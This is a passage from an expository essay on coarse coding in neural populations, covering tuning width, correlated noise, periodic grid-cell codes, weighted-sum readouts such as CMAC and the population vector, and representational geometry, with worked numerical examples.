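Broad tuning also uses more impulses. If each neuron keeps the same peak firing rate, the number of impulses scales as w<sup>k</sup> and the information as w<sup>k−2</sup>, so the information per impulse falls as 1/w<sup>2</sup> in any number of dimensions. Having units on more often made coarse coding efficient in the noiseless analysis, but it is a disadvantage for a brain that has to limit its impulses.

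Harel and Meir (2019), in *Optimal Multivariate Tuning with Neuron-Level and Population-Level Energy Constraints*, minimised the mean squared error directly under energy constraints, without using Fisher information. They found that a finite best width requires limiting the population's total firing as well as each neuron's firing rate. When there was little time to collect impulses, the best two-dimensional code encoded only the dimension that varied more. Optimising Fisher information instead gave qualitatively misleading answers about the best tuning and how it depends on time and energy.

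### Noise that units share

Adding up the units' information assumes that their noise is independent. Suppose the point on the line is at 50, halfway between the centres of units 4 and 5. When it moves to the right, unit 4's activity falls and unit 5's rises by the same amount. Noise that raises both activities equally does not change their difference, so the estimate stays the same. But noise that lowers unit 4's activity and raises unit 5's looks exactly like a movement of the point, even if the noise in each unit is the same size as before.

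In *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, Pouget, Denève and colleagues (1999) argued that whether narrow or wide curves are better depends critically on the covariance of the noise, that is, on how the fluctuations of different neurons vary together, so there is no general answer. They attributed the common belief that sharpening improves a code up to a point and then harms it to faulty technical analysis or wrong assumptions about noise. They reached the same conclusion about raising the height of the tuning curves. Zhang and Sejnowski's rule therefore describes what happens when width changes and the noise stays of a suitable kind, but in a real circuit the connections that change the tuning may also change the noise.

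Some shared noise can't be averaged away. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains why such noise may be present in the cortex. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit its noise. If the input about the point's position jitters by half a step, every cortical unit responds to the jittered position. Adding units shrinks the part of the squared error that comes from independent noise, but the jitter still contributes 0.25. The typical error therefore can't fall below half a step with any number of units, broad or narrow.

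*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* looked for this effect in neural recordings. It measured how well a weighted sum of the recorded activity could distinguish the directions in which a pattern drifted, and reported that correlated noise limited the information for all directions.

Imprecise connections can impose a similar limit. Hendler, Segev and Shamir (2026), in *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning*, modelled a *readout*, the weighted sum that later neurons take of a population's activity. The readout had to tell which of two intervals contained a target and which a distractor. By "coarse-tuning" they mean random errors in the weights, not broad tuning curves. The simplest readout weights every neuron equally. If the noise of every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.05, this readout gains little from adding neurons beyond a few multiples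 of twenty, and its squared signal-to-noise ratio can never exceed twenty times that of one neuron. The best readout uses the differences between neurons to avoid the shared noise, so it keeps improving as the population grows, as long as its weights are exact.

Hendler and colleagues then added errors to the weights. If the errors shrink as 1/N for N neurons, as the weights do, the best readout's squared signal-to-noise ratio still grows in proportion to N. If they shrink only as 1/√N, the noise they let through stays constant and accuracy levels off. The equal-weight readout may then do better than the supposedly optimal one. Adding layers and recurrent connections didn't remove this limit. Hendler and colleagues consider the 1/√N case the most realistic, because with smaller errors the model loses the variety that experimenters see among neurons' responses. Their model makes a binary choice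 rather than estimating a continuous variable, but it shows that a large population can be less accurate in use than its Fisher information suggests.

### Large errors and repeating fields

Fisher information can overstate precision even when the noise is independent. If the twelve tents on the line are 10 wide, they just stop overlapping. The slope is then 1/5, the Fisher information is 16, and the smallest typical error appears to be 0.25 steps, which is better than with any of the wider tents. But points at 43 and 47 both give unit 4 an activity of 0.6 and leave every other unit off. The activities can't distinguish the two points, and a wrong guess is off by four steps.

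Fisher information does not capture this because it depends only on the slopes near the true value. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) gives an example with a bell-shaped curve and a steadily rising one that match in steepness at every value. Their Fisher information is therefore identical everywhere, but the rising curve conveys strictly more about the value overall because it has a different height at each value.

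Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023), in *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, studied periodic tuning curves, which have several evenly spaced peaks. Grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at many regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, have such curves. Fitting two peaks into the range, each half as wide, leaves the same share of units active but doubles the slopes, which quadruples the Fisher information. However, different points can then produce the same activities, as 47 and 117 do if every unit's curve repeats every 70 steps.

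Groups of units with different periods can resolve the ambiguity, but noise may bring it back. Suppose one group repeats every 70 steps and another every 60. For a point at 47, the first group's candidates are 47 and 117 and the second's are 47 and 107, so the only match is 47. If noise shifts the first group's estimates down by 5 and the second's up by 5, the candidates become 42 and 112 for the first group and 52 and 112 for the second. The only match is now 112, which is 65 steps from the true position. Lenninger and colleagues call such errors catastrophic. They become rarer as the units fire more impulses, so a code needs enough time to become reliable.

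In simulated populations of 600 neurons, codes with higher Fisher information generally took longer to bring their squared error within a factor of two of the Cramér–Rao bound. In one comparison with a two-dimensional stimulus, the single-peaked population had the smaller mean squared error for about the first 30 milliseconds. The periodic population then overtook it, but still made rare errors that spanned much of the stimulus range. Background firing of only two impulses per second increased the difference between the codes. In two dimensions, only a purely single-peaked code and a code whose periods were nearly as long as the range eliminated large errors within 40 milliseconds.

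Lenninger and colleagues also built a small network of spiking neurons and made the stimulus jump from one value to another. The readout settled on the new value more slowly when the tuning curves were periodic, because some of the input neurons responded to both values and kept driving it toward the old one. They suggest that neurons early in the visual system have single peaks because vision has to be fast.

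Periodic curves work better when a network must hold a value in memory. Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, studied continuous attractor networks, in which recurrent connections keep a pattern of activity going after the input has ended. Ideally, such a network has a stable pattern for every position, but noise makes the stored position drift. Giving the network a limited number of separate stable patterns stops the drift, but then it can store only that many positions. In an earlier model with single-peaked units, eight stable positions were robust, but with sixteen, noise pushed the network from one to the next. Cotteret and colleagues call this a dilemma between stability and resolution. By resolution they mean how finely a network can hold one value, which is accuracy in the sense used above.

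Their explanation counts boundaries, as Hinton and colleagues did. Along a line, N units with one field each switch on or off at most 2N times in total, and these changes are divided among all the stable patterns. With more patterns, fewer changes separate neighbours, so noise can more easily turn one pattern into another. A unit with many fields makes two changes per field, which allows many more patterns at the same separation.

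With 4,096 units of this kind, the network held a position on a one-metre track to within millimetres, even with random noise as large as the weights in its connections and a tenth of its units reset at random at every step. The drift shrank a little more slowly than the number of fields grew, which Cotteret and colleagues attribute to interference among the larger number of stored patterns. Such a memory can correct its pattern towards a stored one at every step. A visual area that has only a few tens of milliseconds to produce a reliable signal has much less chance to make such corrections, so the ambiguity of repeating fields is harmful there.

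## How does the rest of a network use a coarse-coded value?

A population of units that encodes a value precisely is still useless if later units can't turn its pattern into the right response. Hinton and colleagues saw no point in coarse coding if a network must recode the value in finely tuned units before it can affect anything else. The 1,000 circular zones of radius 0.1 divide the square into about 126,000 regions, so adding a layer with one unit per region would eliminate the saving in units. The broad units therefore have to drive later units directly.

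### Weighted sums of tuning curves

A later unit usually receives a weighted sum of the activities. If f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the tuning curve of unit i and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of its connection, the sum is

R(x) = w<sub>1</sub> f<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub> f<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>n</sub> f<sub>n</sub>(x).

R is a curve over the encoded quantity. Changing the weights changes its shape, but the tuning curves limit which shapes are possible.

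Suppose the quantity is a count from 1 to 100, and eleven units have tent-shaped tuning curves centred on 0, 10, 20, ..., 100. Each unit's activity is 1 at its centre and 0 at 20 or more steps away. A count of 47 gives the units centred on 30, 40, 50 and 60 activities of 0.15, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.35.

A later unit will turn on only when the count is more than 60 if it has a threshold of 0 and weights of −1 from every unit centred below 60, 0 from the unit centred on 60, and +1 from every unit centred above it. The weighted sum is −2 at a count of 40, rises steadily through 0 at 60, and reaches 2 at 80. If every activity carried an independent error of about 0.05, the sum would be off by about 0.16. The unit would then make mistakes when the count was within a step or two of 60, but almost never when it was five steps away.

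No weights will produce a unit that turns on for every odd count and no even count. Every tent is a straight line between one multiple of ten and the next, so any weighted sum of tents is also straight there. The sum at 42 is therefore halfway between the sums at 41 and 43. If both of those exceed the threshold, so does the sum at 42, and the unit turns on for an even count.

Smoother curves and more units don't make the odd-number detector work in practice. Suppose every count has a bell-shaped unit, and the weights rise and fall as a wave along the line. The weighted sum is a wave with the same period, but it is flatter because the bells average neighbouring weights together. If the bells have a standard deviation of 8, about as broad as the tents, a wave that repeats every 100 counts keeps 88 per cent of its height. A wave that repeats every 50 counts keeps 60 per cent, and one that repeats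 every 20 keeps only 4 per cent. Oddness repeats every 2 counts. Even with bells whose standard deviation is 2, the weights would have to alternate between about plus and minus 37 million to give an output of plus or minus 1, and even slight noise in the activities would swamp that output. A later unit can therefore compute in one step only functions that vary slowly compared with the width of the tuning curves.

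### The average of the neighbours

Hinton and colleagues expressed this limit as a rule of thumb. Nearby values activate similar sets of units and so tend to have similar effects. Coarse coding is therefore useful only if the effect a value should have is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours should have. They thought this was nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, and that the scale at which it fails sets an upper limit on the size of the receptive fields. The rule applies to the weighted sum rather than to the final response. The "more than 60" unit switches abruptly between 60 and 61 because of its threshold, but its weighted sum rises gradually.

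They also saw a possible sign of coarse coding in human vision. In many geometric illusions, lines affect one another over distances much greater than people's uncertainty about where the lines are. One would expect this if broadly tuned units encoded the lines' positions accurately, because the units that respond to one line would also respond to others some distance away.

Some tasks don't obey the rule at all. Words with similar spellings usually have unrelated meanings, so a network that maps spelling to meaning can't rely on neighbours. Hinton and colleagues showed that distributed units could still do the job. In their scheme, each unit in a middle layer responds to a whole set of words, such as all those that begin with a certain pair of letters, and excites every element of meaning that any word in the set has. An element turns on only if every active middle unit excites it. The correct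 elements always pass this test. A wrong one passes with probability

f = (1 − (1 − p)<sup>w−1</sup>)<sup>u</sup>,

where p is the proportion of words whose meaning includes that element, w is the number of words in each set and u is the number of active middle units. With p = 0.01, sets of ten words and five active units, f is about five in a million. The scheme works because the sets overlap in many different ways and each meaning uses few elements. Broad fields along a line lack that variety, since neighbouring counts fall in almost the same fields.

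### Recovering the value, or only responding to it

The smooth functions that a weighted sum can compute include the value itself. In the count example, weighting each unit by half its centre gives the count. For a count of 47, the sum is 15 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.65 + 25 × 0.85 + 30 × 0.35 = 47. This works for every count from 10 to 90 but fails closer to the ends of the scale, where units are missing on one side.

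The best-known readout of this kind is the *population vector*, which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues developed in the 1980s. They recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that were reaching for lit buttons. Most neurons changed their firing rate with movements in almost any direction. A neuron fired fastest for one preferred direction, and its rate fell off with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the movement. To estimate the movement, the researchers drew an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction, as long as the change in its firing rate from a baseline, and reversed the arrow if the rate had dropped. The sum of 224 such arrows pointed close to the direction in which the arm moved.

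For example, four idealised neurons might have preferred directions of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a plane while the arm moves at 30°. Their changes in firing are the cosines of the angles between the movement and their preferred directions, which are 0.87, 0.50, −0.87 and −0.50. Each neuron contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, scaled by its change in firing. The arrows add up to 1.73 horizontally and 1.00 vertically, which is an arrow at 30°. Each coordinate of the total is a weighted sum of the changes in firing, and the weights are the coordinates of the preferred directions. The method needs those directions to be evenly spread. Without the neuron at 180°, the horizontal total would be 0.87 and the estimate would be 49°.

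The experimenters computed the population vector, but the monkey's brain doesn't have to. A weighted sum of the same neurons could make a muscle contract by the right amount without any neuron representing the direction itself. The "more than 60" unit is a simple example. Its sum is 2 at both 80 and 90, so it can't distinguish these counts, and nothing in the circuit has an activity equal to the count. A network could instead recover the count with the half-centre weights and compare it with 60. The two circuits would respond identically, but only the second would compute the count.

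### Tables whose entries overlap

Engineers have used the same principle to learn functions that are too complicated to write down. *A New Approach to Manipulator Control* (Albus, 1975) describes a system for controlling the joints of a robot arm. The right signal to a joint depends on positions, speeds, loads and commands from higher levels, and the equations become unmanageable as more of these are included. The system, called the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller (CMAC), looks up the signal in a table instead. Theories of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement, inspired its design.

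In CMAC, each input activates a small set of cells and the output is the sum of their weights, whereas an ordinary table has one entry per input. Albus gave an example with twelve cells, A to L, and inputs from 1 to 9, each of which activates four cells. Input 1 activates A, B, C and D, whose weights are 3, 3, 2 and 2, so the output is 10. Input 2 activates E, whose weight is 2, instead of A, so the output is 9. Neighbouring inputs share three of their four cells, so their outputs differ only by the difference between the two weights they don't share. Inputs four or more steps apart share no cells, so their outputs are independent.

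Albus thought this suited robot arms because the signal a joint needs usually changes little between nearby situations, while the signal for one situation doesn't help predict the signal for a very different one. The overlap spreads what the system learns about one input to its neighbours. Where neighbouring inputs need very different outputs, correcting the output for one spoils it for the other, which Albus called learning interference. Repeated correction can overcome it, but only by building up large weights on the few cells that the two inputs don't share, much as the odd-number detector needed enormous weights. His companion paper, *Data Storage in the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller*, states that the storage procedure converges when the control function is sufficiently smooth.

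With several inputs, the table would be too big to store. Ten inputs with 30 values each have about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> combinations. Albus therefore assigned the cells pseudorandomly to a much smaller number of memory locations, so unrelated cells sometimes share a weight. If each input activates 20 cells and the memory has 2,000 locations, two unrelated inputs share no locations about 82 per cent of the time and more than one less than 2 per cent of the time. Sharing a single location changes the output little, because 20 weights contribute to the output.

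CMAC, now usually called tile coding, became popular in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Sutton's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996) described it as sparse coarse coding. Offset grids cover the space of possible situations, much like Sullins's shifted grids for dots, and the program estimates future reward by adding up the weights of the tiles that contain the current situation.

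In one of Sutton's tasks, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill by first backing away from it. Ten grids of 9 by 9 tiles were enough to learn this, so 810 tiles represented a continuous range of positions and speeds. Another task was to swing up a two-jointed robot, whose state takes four numbers to specify. Sutton used 48 grids for this, with 18,648 tiles in total. Some grids ignored one, two or three of the numbers, which made their tiles as broad as possible in those dimensions.

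Earlier researchers had reported failures on the simpler tasks, mostly with methods in which every adjustment changed the estimate everywhere. Sutton's programs succeeded on all the tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coarse coding, because his programs also learned from situations that arose while they ran, whereas the earlier ones used a model of the task to work through a fixed set of situations.

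### How far a lesson spreads

Dorrell and Latham (2026), in *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*, give this kind of generalisation a precise form. They model circuits such as the cerebellum and the fly's smell-learning centre, in which a large layer of units with fixed inputs feeds a few output units, and learning changes only the output weights. The similarity of two inputs, called the *kernel*, is the product of their activities, unit by unit, added up:

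k(x, x′) = f<sub>1</sub>(x) f<sub>1</sub>(x′) + … + f<sub>n</sub>(x) f<sub>n</sub>(x′).

If the network learns from a single example that input x should give output z, the smallest weights that achieve this give any other input x′ the output z × k(x, x′) / k(x, x).

In the count example, suppose the network learns that 50 should give an output of 1. The formula then gives 0.83 for a count of 55, 0.67 for 60, 0.17 for 70 and 0 for 80 or more. Learning at 50 affects other counts only as far as the tuning curves overlap. With more examples, such networks most easily learn functions that give similar outputs for inputs with similar activity patterns. Dorrell and Latham used this to interpret recent wiring diagrams, in which the connections into the large layer are not quite random. In their model, a function is easier to learn if it depends on inputs with more connections than average, or on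 inputs that tend to connect to the same units. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (2022) applies a similar analysis to a readout neuron that learns from a population code.

So choosing a tuning width also means assuming something about the task. Broad curves let a network learn a smooth function from few examples, while narrow curves allow more detailed functions but need examples from every part of the range.

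### Combining two coded quantities

A response often depends on two quantities at once. When a person reaches for an object they see, their brain has to combine the position of the object's image on the retina with the position of the eyes. Along one dimension, the object's direction relative to the head is the sum of the two angles. A weighted sum of neural activities would be enough to compute this if each angle were represented by a single activity proportional to it. But neurons in visual areas typically have bell-shaped receptive fields, and many of the cells that use the result respond only to a limited range of directions relative to the head.

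A cell for objects straight ahead of the head must turn on for a retinal angle of 0° with the eyes at 0° and for 20° with the eyes at −20°, but not for the two mixed pairs. Separate populations for retinal angle and eye position can't drive this cell directly, for the same reason that the separate X and Y groups couldn't pick out two dots and reject the false pair. The same problem arises when an attention head, a component that lets a language model relate different places in a text, compares two counts.

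Hinton and colleagues used a tiny vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg", "lig" and anything that ends in "f" are not. Units for single letters can't separate the words from the non-words here either, but units for the pairs "wi" and "le", together with one for the final "g", can. The network needs units that respond to combinations of letters, but not a unit for every whole word.

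In *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, Pouget and Sejnowski (1997) proposed that neurons in the parietal cortex are combination units of this kind. These neurons have a receptive field at a fixed place on the retina, but the strength of their response depends on where the eyes point. Pouget and Sejnowski modelled each neuron's response as a bell-shaped function of retinal position multiplied by an S-shaped function of eye position. These products are *basis functions*, meaning that weighted sums of enough of them can approximate any function of the two variables, as sums of sine waves can approximate other curves.

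They simulated 121 such units, one for each pairing of eleven retinal positions with eleven eye positions. Using 441 example pairs of angles, they adjusted the weights to two output units until the outputs were within 3 per cent of their targets on average. One output had a receptive field fixed relative to the head, and the other's was fixed on the retina. Both outputs drew on the same 121 units through different weights, so the population encoded both positions, and each was equally available in a single step.

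Multiplication is essential here because any weighted sum of units that each add a function of retinal position to a function of eye position has that same additive form. In data that Pouget and Sejnowski reviewed, at least 71 per cent of the parietal neurons tested did not simply add the two signals, although researchers had mapped the full receptive fields of only seven cells at several eye positions.

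Cosine-tuned neurons, like those behind the population vector, limit what a later unit can compute from a weighted sum of their responses. For directions in a plane, any such sum is a constant plus a single cosine, with one peak and one trough opposite it. No choice of weights can therefore make the unit respond to leftward and rightward movements but not to upward and downward ones. Cosine curves are about as broad as tuning can be, and they work well for recovering or rotating a direction but not for much else.

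Basis functions need many units because, like the grid of small zones, they must cover every combination of values. With eleven steps for each of six quantities, that takes about 1.8 million units. Pouget and Sejnowski suggested that the brain might use several modules, each combining only a few signals. They also pointed out that a network trained for one particular task needs far fewer units, but those units won't work as well for other tasks.

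### Reading one variable while others change

The same activities usually also depend on things that a later unit should ignore. A unit that reads out an object's position, for example, should ignore its size, its orientation and the background. Because these can vary, one position corresponds to a cloud of activity vectors, and a single set of weights has to give about the same answer for all of them. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) quantifies how hard this is. For each of P values of the variable, the weighted sum must be within a tolerance ε of the right answer for every activity vector in the cloud. The *regression capacity* is the largest ratio of P to the number of units N at which suitable weights exist.

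When each cloud is a single point and no error is allowed, the capacity is 1, because N units can match N arbitrary answers. Capacity rises with the tolerance and falls as the clouds grow wider or spread into more dimensions. In principle, a hundred bell-shaped units could therefore give any hundred answers, including the odd-number detector's, because the theory doesn't limit the size of the weights. But with weights of 37 million, noise pushes the sum far outside any reasonable tolerance.

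Slatton and colleagues derived exact formulas for synthetic models in which the clouds for neighbouring values are no more alike than those for distant ones. The formulas therefore describe the effect of irrelevant variation well, but not the advantage of smoothness. Their method for real data does not assume this lack of smoothness. They applied it to recordings from monkeys viewing objects against varied backgrounds, and estimated how many neurons a reader would need to recover an object's size or position. The number fell from the raw image to V4, an intermediate visual area, and again from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, a later one.

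### Weights on units, functions over the variable

In all these cases, learning adjusts the weights from individual units, such as the one centred on 70, because there is no connection from "the count" itself. If we treat each unit as detecting a discrete property, we can explain each weight on its own. The weight from the unit centred on 70 is positive because a count somewhere around 70 is evidence that the count is more than 60. But these separate explanations don't include the exact crossing point at 60. If we treat the count as a continuous variable, we can describe the crossing directly, as a curve that rises with the count and passes through zero at 60. We can also explain briefly that the odd-number detector fails because oddness changes too quickly along the line.

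Different weights can produce the same curve. If we add 10 to the weight from the unit centred on 0, subtract 10 from the next, and keep alternating, the changes cancel exactly for every count from 10 to 90, so the sum stays the same. But if the activities have independent errors of 0.05, the original sum is off by about 0.16 and the altered one by about 1.7, which is nearly as large as the signal ever gets. Predicting that the altered readout will often fail therefore requires knowing the individual weights as well as the function they compute.

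## Can either description be derived from the other?

Three units are enough to show that quite different weights can give the same readout, and that quite different tuning curves can give the same representation of a variable.

### Three units that trace a circle

Suppose three units respond to an angle, such as the direction of a movement. Each has an activity of 1 + cos(angle − preferred angle), and their preferred angles are 0°, 120° and 240°. At 0° the activities are (2, 0.5, 0.5), and at 60° they are (1.5, 1.5, 0). The tuning is very broad, since each unit's activity is zero only at the angle opposite its preferred angle.

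Three cosines spaced 120° apart always add up to zero, so the three activities add up to 3 and every activation vector lies on the same plane. The squares of the three cosines add up to 1.5, so every vector is also the same distance, √1.5 (about 1.22), from the point (1, 1, 1), which is on that plane. The vectors therefore lie on a circle, and as the angle goes from 0° to 360°, the vector goes around it once.

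These three units form set A. Set B also has three units, whose activities are √1.5 times the cosine of the angle, √1.5 times its sine, and a constant √3.

| Angle | Set A | Set B | Distance from the vector for 0°, in either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.22, 0, 1.73) | 0 |
| 60° | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | (0.61, 1.06, 1.73) | 1.22 |
| 120° | (0.5, 2, 0.5) | (−0.61, 1.06, 1.73) | 2.12 |
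| 180° | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | (−1.22, 0, 1.73) | 2.45 |

In both sets, the vectors for two angles that differ by d are √(3(1 − cos d)) apart. The distances match because rotating the three axes of the activation space, while leaving the circle in place, turns the coordinates of set A into those of set B. The first unit of set B, for example, is (2A<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>2</sub> − A<sub>3</sub>)/√6, where A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and A<sub>3</sub> are the activities in set A.

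In the continuous-variable description, both sets encode an angle as a position on a circle of radius 1.22. The discrete-property descriptions have nothing in common. Set A has three detectors, for directions around 0°, 120° and 240°. Set B has one unit for how far the movement goes to the right, one for how far it goes up, and one whose activity never changes.

A later unit can get the same information from either set. For its weighted sum to equal cos(angle − 30°), which peaks at 30°, the unit needs weights of 0.58, 0 and −0.58 on set A, or 0.71, 0.41 and 0 on set B. If every activity has an independent error of about 0.05, either sum has an error of about 0.04.

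### What the distances leave out

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) call the full set of distances between activation vectors the *representational geometry*. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, they explain that the tuning curves and the noise together determine the geometry, but the geometry doesn't determine the tuning curves. Each tuning curve is the projection of the curve of activation vectors onto one axis, and projecting the same curve onto a different set of axes can give different tuning curves.

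How easily two activity vectors can be told apart depends on the distance between them relative to the noise. If unit 1 of set A is much noisier than the other two, vectors that differ mainly in unit 1's activity are harder to tell apart than vectors equally far apart along another axis. Kriegeskorte and Wei therefore measure distances after transforming the activities so that the noise is the same in every direction. The resulting geometry is enough to work out the Fisher information and how well an ideal observer could distinguish any two values. They add that it isn't clear whether such a transformation always exists, particularly when the noise changes with the stimulus in a complicated way.

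Deriving the geometry from the tuning discards how the information is distributed among the units. This distribution matters when a later unit connects to only some of them, or when some are damaged. Any two units of set A are enough to determine the angle. Set B still determines the angle without its constant unit, but without the sine unit, 60° and 300° produce the same activities.

We also lose information if we start from the detectors but keep only a list of the properties they signal. If we record only whether the angle is within 90° of each preferred angle in set A, there are only six possible lists, one for each 60° stretch of the circle, and 0° and 25° give the same one. Such a list also doesn't determine how far apart the vectors are. Kriegeskorte and Wei compared narrow and wide tuning curves with the same preferred orientations. With narrow curves, two orientations 90° apart may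 be no farther apart in activation space than two that are 45° apart, because neither pair shares any active neurons. With wide curves, the distance keeps growing as the orientations move from 45° to 90° apart.

### What non-negative activity restores

Two of the units in set B go negative, so they can't represent firing rates as they stand. Raising their baselines fixes this without changing the distances. The two activities become √1.5(1 + cos) and √1.5(1 + sin), which are never negative, and the third unit stays silent.

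Now suppose that activities must also stay at or below 2. If the activities of three units trace this circle at a constant speed, each is a baseline plus a cosine, and the squared heights of the three cosines must add up to 3. Staying between 0 and 2 limits each height to at most 1, so all three must be exactly 1. Every unit then has an activity of 1 + cos(angle − preferred angle), as in set A. The limits on activity therefore determine the shape of the tuning curves but not the preferred angles. Moving all three preferred angles by 30°, to 30°, 150° and 270°, leaves every distance the same.

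The two raised units each peak at 2.45, which is above the upper limit. Without that limit, energy use could favour them, because their combined activity averages 2.45, whereas the total for set A is always 3, so they would use fewer impulses. Kriegeskorte and Wei list limited range and energy use among the reasons a brain might develop one set of tuning curves rather than another with the same geometry. They also suggest that some tuning curves may be easier to learn, or easier for later areas to use.

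*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) sorts constraints on a network by the freedom they remove. Without a penalty on activity, a network could multiply all its activities by ten, divide the outgoing weights by ten and work as before. Penalizing energy use removes this freedom to rescale, and requiring activities to be non-negative removes the freedom to rotate them.

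*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) works out when non-negative activity fixes the tuning curves. It considers populations that share the same set of dot products between activation vectors, so that each population is a rotation or reflection of any other. If the tuning curves are "different enough", any rotation or reflection that does more than reorder the units makes some activity negative. The non-negative populations then all have the same tuning curves and can differ only in the order of their units.

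We can plot the activities of two units as points on a plane. If some values activate only the first unit and others only the second, there are points on both axes, and rotating the points either way makes some activities negative. If both units are always somewhat active, no point touches an axis, and the points can be rotated a little without any activity becoming negative. Dorrell and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped tuning curves on a line. When the curves are well separated, they are the only possible pair. When the curves were moved closer so that they overlapped, the researchers could rotate them into two quite different curves that were also never negative. Overlap can therefore make the individual detectors less well determined.

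Dorrell and colleagues applied the same test to grid cells, which fall into groups whose firing fields each repeat at their own spacing. Cells from two groups pass the test unless one group's spatial frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's, in which case a mixture of the two patterns would have worked as well or better. They think this result explains why each group has its own neurons.

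The statistics of the variable can also decide which detectors are best. In the retina, some quantities have both an ON neuron, whose activity rises with the quantity, and an OFF neuron, whose activity falls. In Dorrell and colleagues' model of a single variable I, the most efficient non-negative code uses only ON neurons if the probability that I is zero exceeds (mean of I)<sup>2</sup> / (mean of I<sup>2</sup>). If I is sometimes zero and otherwise evenly spread between 0 and 1, this threshold is about 43 per cent. The most efficient code therefore uses both kinds of neuron when I is zero 30 per cent of the time, and only ON neurons when I is zero 60 per cent of the time, although both codes represent the same variable.

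*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyzes networks that learn to classify inputs that depend on several hidden variables. If the network has at least as many units as there are variables that matter, the best solution encodes them linearly, but one unit may respond to a mixture of several. If the number of units exactly equals the number of variables, activities are non-negative and activity is penalized, each unit responds to a single variable. The proof assumes that the variables are never negative and are usually small. In the simulations, single-variable units emerged only when the data met this assumption and activities were non-negative. Each such unit is a variable unit in Ballard's sense, so the result doesn't determine the tuning curves when many broadly tuned units share one variable.

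*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that the most popular measures of similarity between representations don't change under rotation. They would therefore rate sets A and B as identical, even though their tuning differs. The paper proposes a measure that instead pairs up units with similar tuning curves, so the result changes under rotation but not when the units are reordered.

### From patterns to a variable

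A tuning curve plots a detector's activation against the variable, so anyone who has the tuning curves already has the variable. Deriving the variable from the activation vectors alone, without knowing which angle produced each one, is harder.

For set A, the vectors would show that there is a single circular quantity. They wouldn't show which point is 0° or which way the angles increase, because rotating or reflecting the circle leaves all the distances unchanged. The relations among the units don't show this either, because every pair's activities have the same correlation, −0.5.

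In less regular populations, the similarities between stimuli can give more clues to the units' preferred angles. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes four units around a ring, each of which responds to half of it. Moving all four preferred angles together changes the similarities between stimuli. Suppose each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle from its preferred angle, or zero where the cosine is negative. If the preferred angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the activity vectors for 0° and 90° are 1.41 apart. If the preferred angles are 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, the same two vectors are only 1 apart. Two networks that encode the angle equally well could therefore have different similarities only because one network's preferred angles are shifted relative to the other's.

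The preferred orientations of real neurons may be distributed unevenly enough to determine the starting point. *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (2026) tested this on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. A decoder used only the correlations among 512 neurons to estimate each one's preferred orientation. It put 59 per cent of the neurons into the correct one of four classes, compared with 40 per cent for always choosing the most common class. Rotating or reflecting all the estimates together would have reduced the error by less than 0.1°, so the decoder had also found the right starting point and direction. In this population, 56 per cent of the neurons preferred orientations within 15° of horizontal or vertical, compared with a third if the preferences were evenly spread.

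The shape of the curve can also mislead someone who has only the activation vectors. The twelve tent-shaped units on the line from 0 to 140 all have zero activation at both ends, because position 0 is at the edge of unit 1's field and position 140 is at the edge of unit 12's. The two ends therefore have the same activation vector, and the curve closes into a loop, which might suggest that the variable is circular. Kriegeskorte and Wei noticed the same effect with bell-shaped tuning curves whenever responses die away at the ends of a scale, and suggested that people might find the two extremes of such a scale somewhat similar.

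### Broad detectors with no quantity behind them

All these examples have some variable to find, but Hinton and colleagues also extended coarse coding to collections of items that don't lie in any continuous space. In their scheme for linking spelling to meaning, for example, each unit responds to a set of items, and the active units together identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. They advised choosing the sets so that an item's membership in one implies something about its membership in others, since the network can store such regularities in its connections.

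*A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) applied coarse coding to symbols. A production system is a program made of rules that each look for certain items in a working memory and then change its contents. In an early version that Touretzky and Hinton described in 1985, the items were triples of letters. One rule let the system replace (F A A) and (F B B) with (G A B) if both were in memory. Their aims included showing that a network could have explicit rules and building a working memory with far fewer units than the number of facts it might have to store.

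Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, describe this memory, which has 2,000 on/off units. An alphabet of 25 letters gives 25<sup>3</sup> = 15,625 possible triples. Each unit has three lists of six randomly chosen letters, and it responds to a triple if the first letter is on its first list, the second on its second and the third on its third. A unit therefore responds to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples, and each triple turns on about 28 units. The network stores a triple by turning on every unit that responds to it. A triple counts as present if all of those units are on.

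Like the circular zones for the dots, these units are broadly tuned and overlap heavily, yet together they identify one triple out of 15,625. A local representation would need a separate unit for each triple. But the units do not jointly encode a quantity. One unit might respond to the letters B, F, K, M, T and W, which have nothing else in common.

The memory has a weakness similar to the crowding of dots. Storing more triples turns on more units, until by chance all the units for some triple that was never stored are on too. Rosenfeld and Touretzky call such a triple a *ghost*. In general, you can't tell ghosts from stored triples by inspecting the memory.

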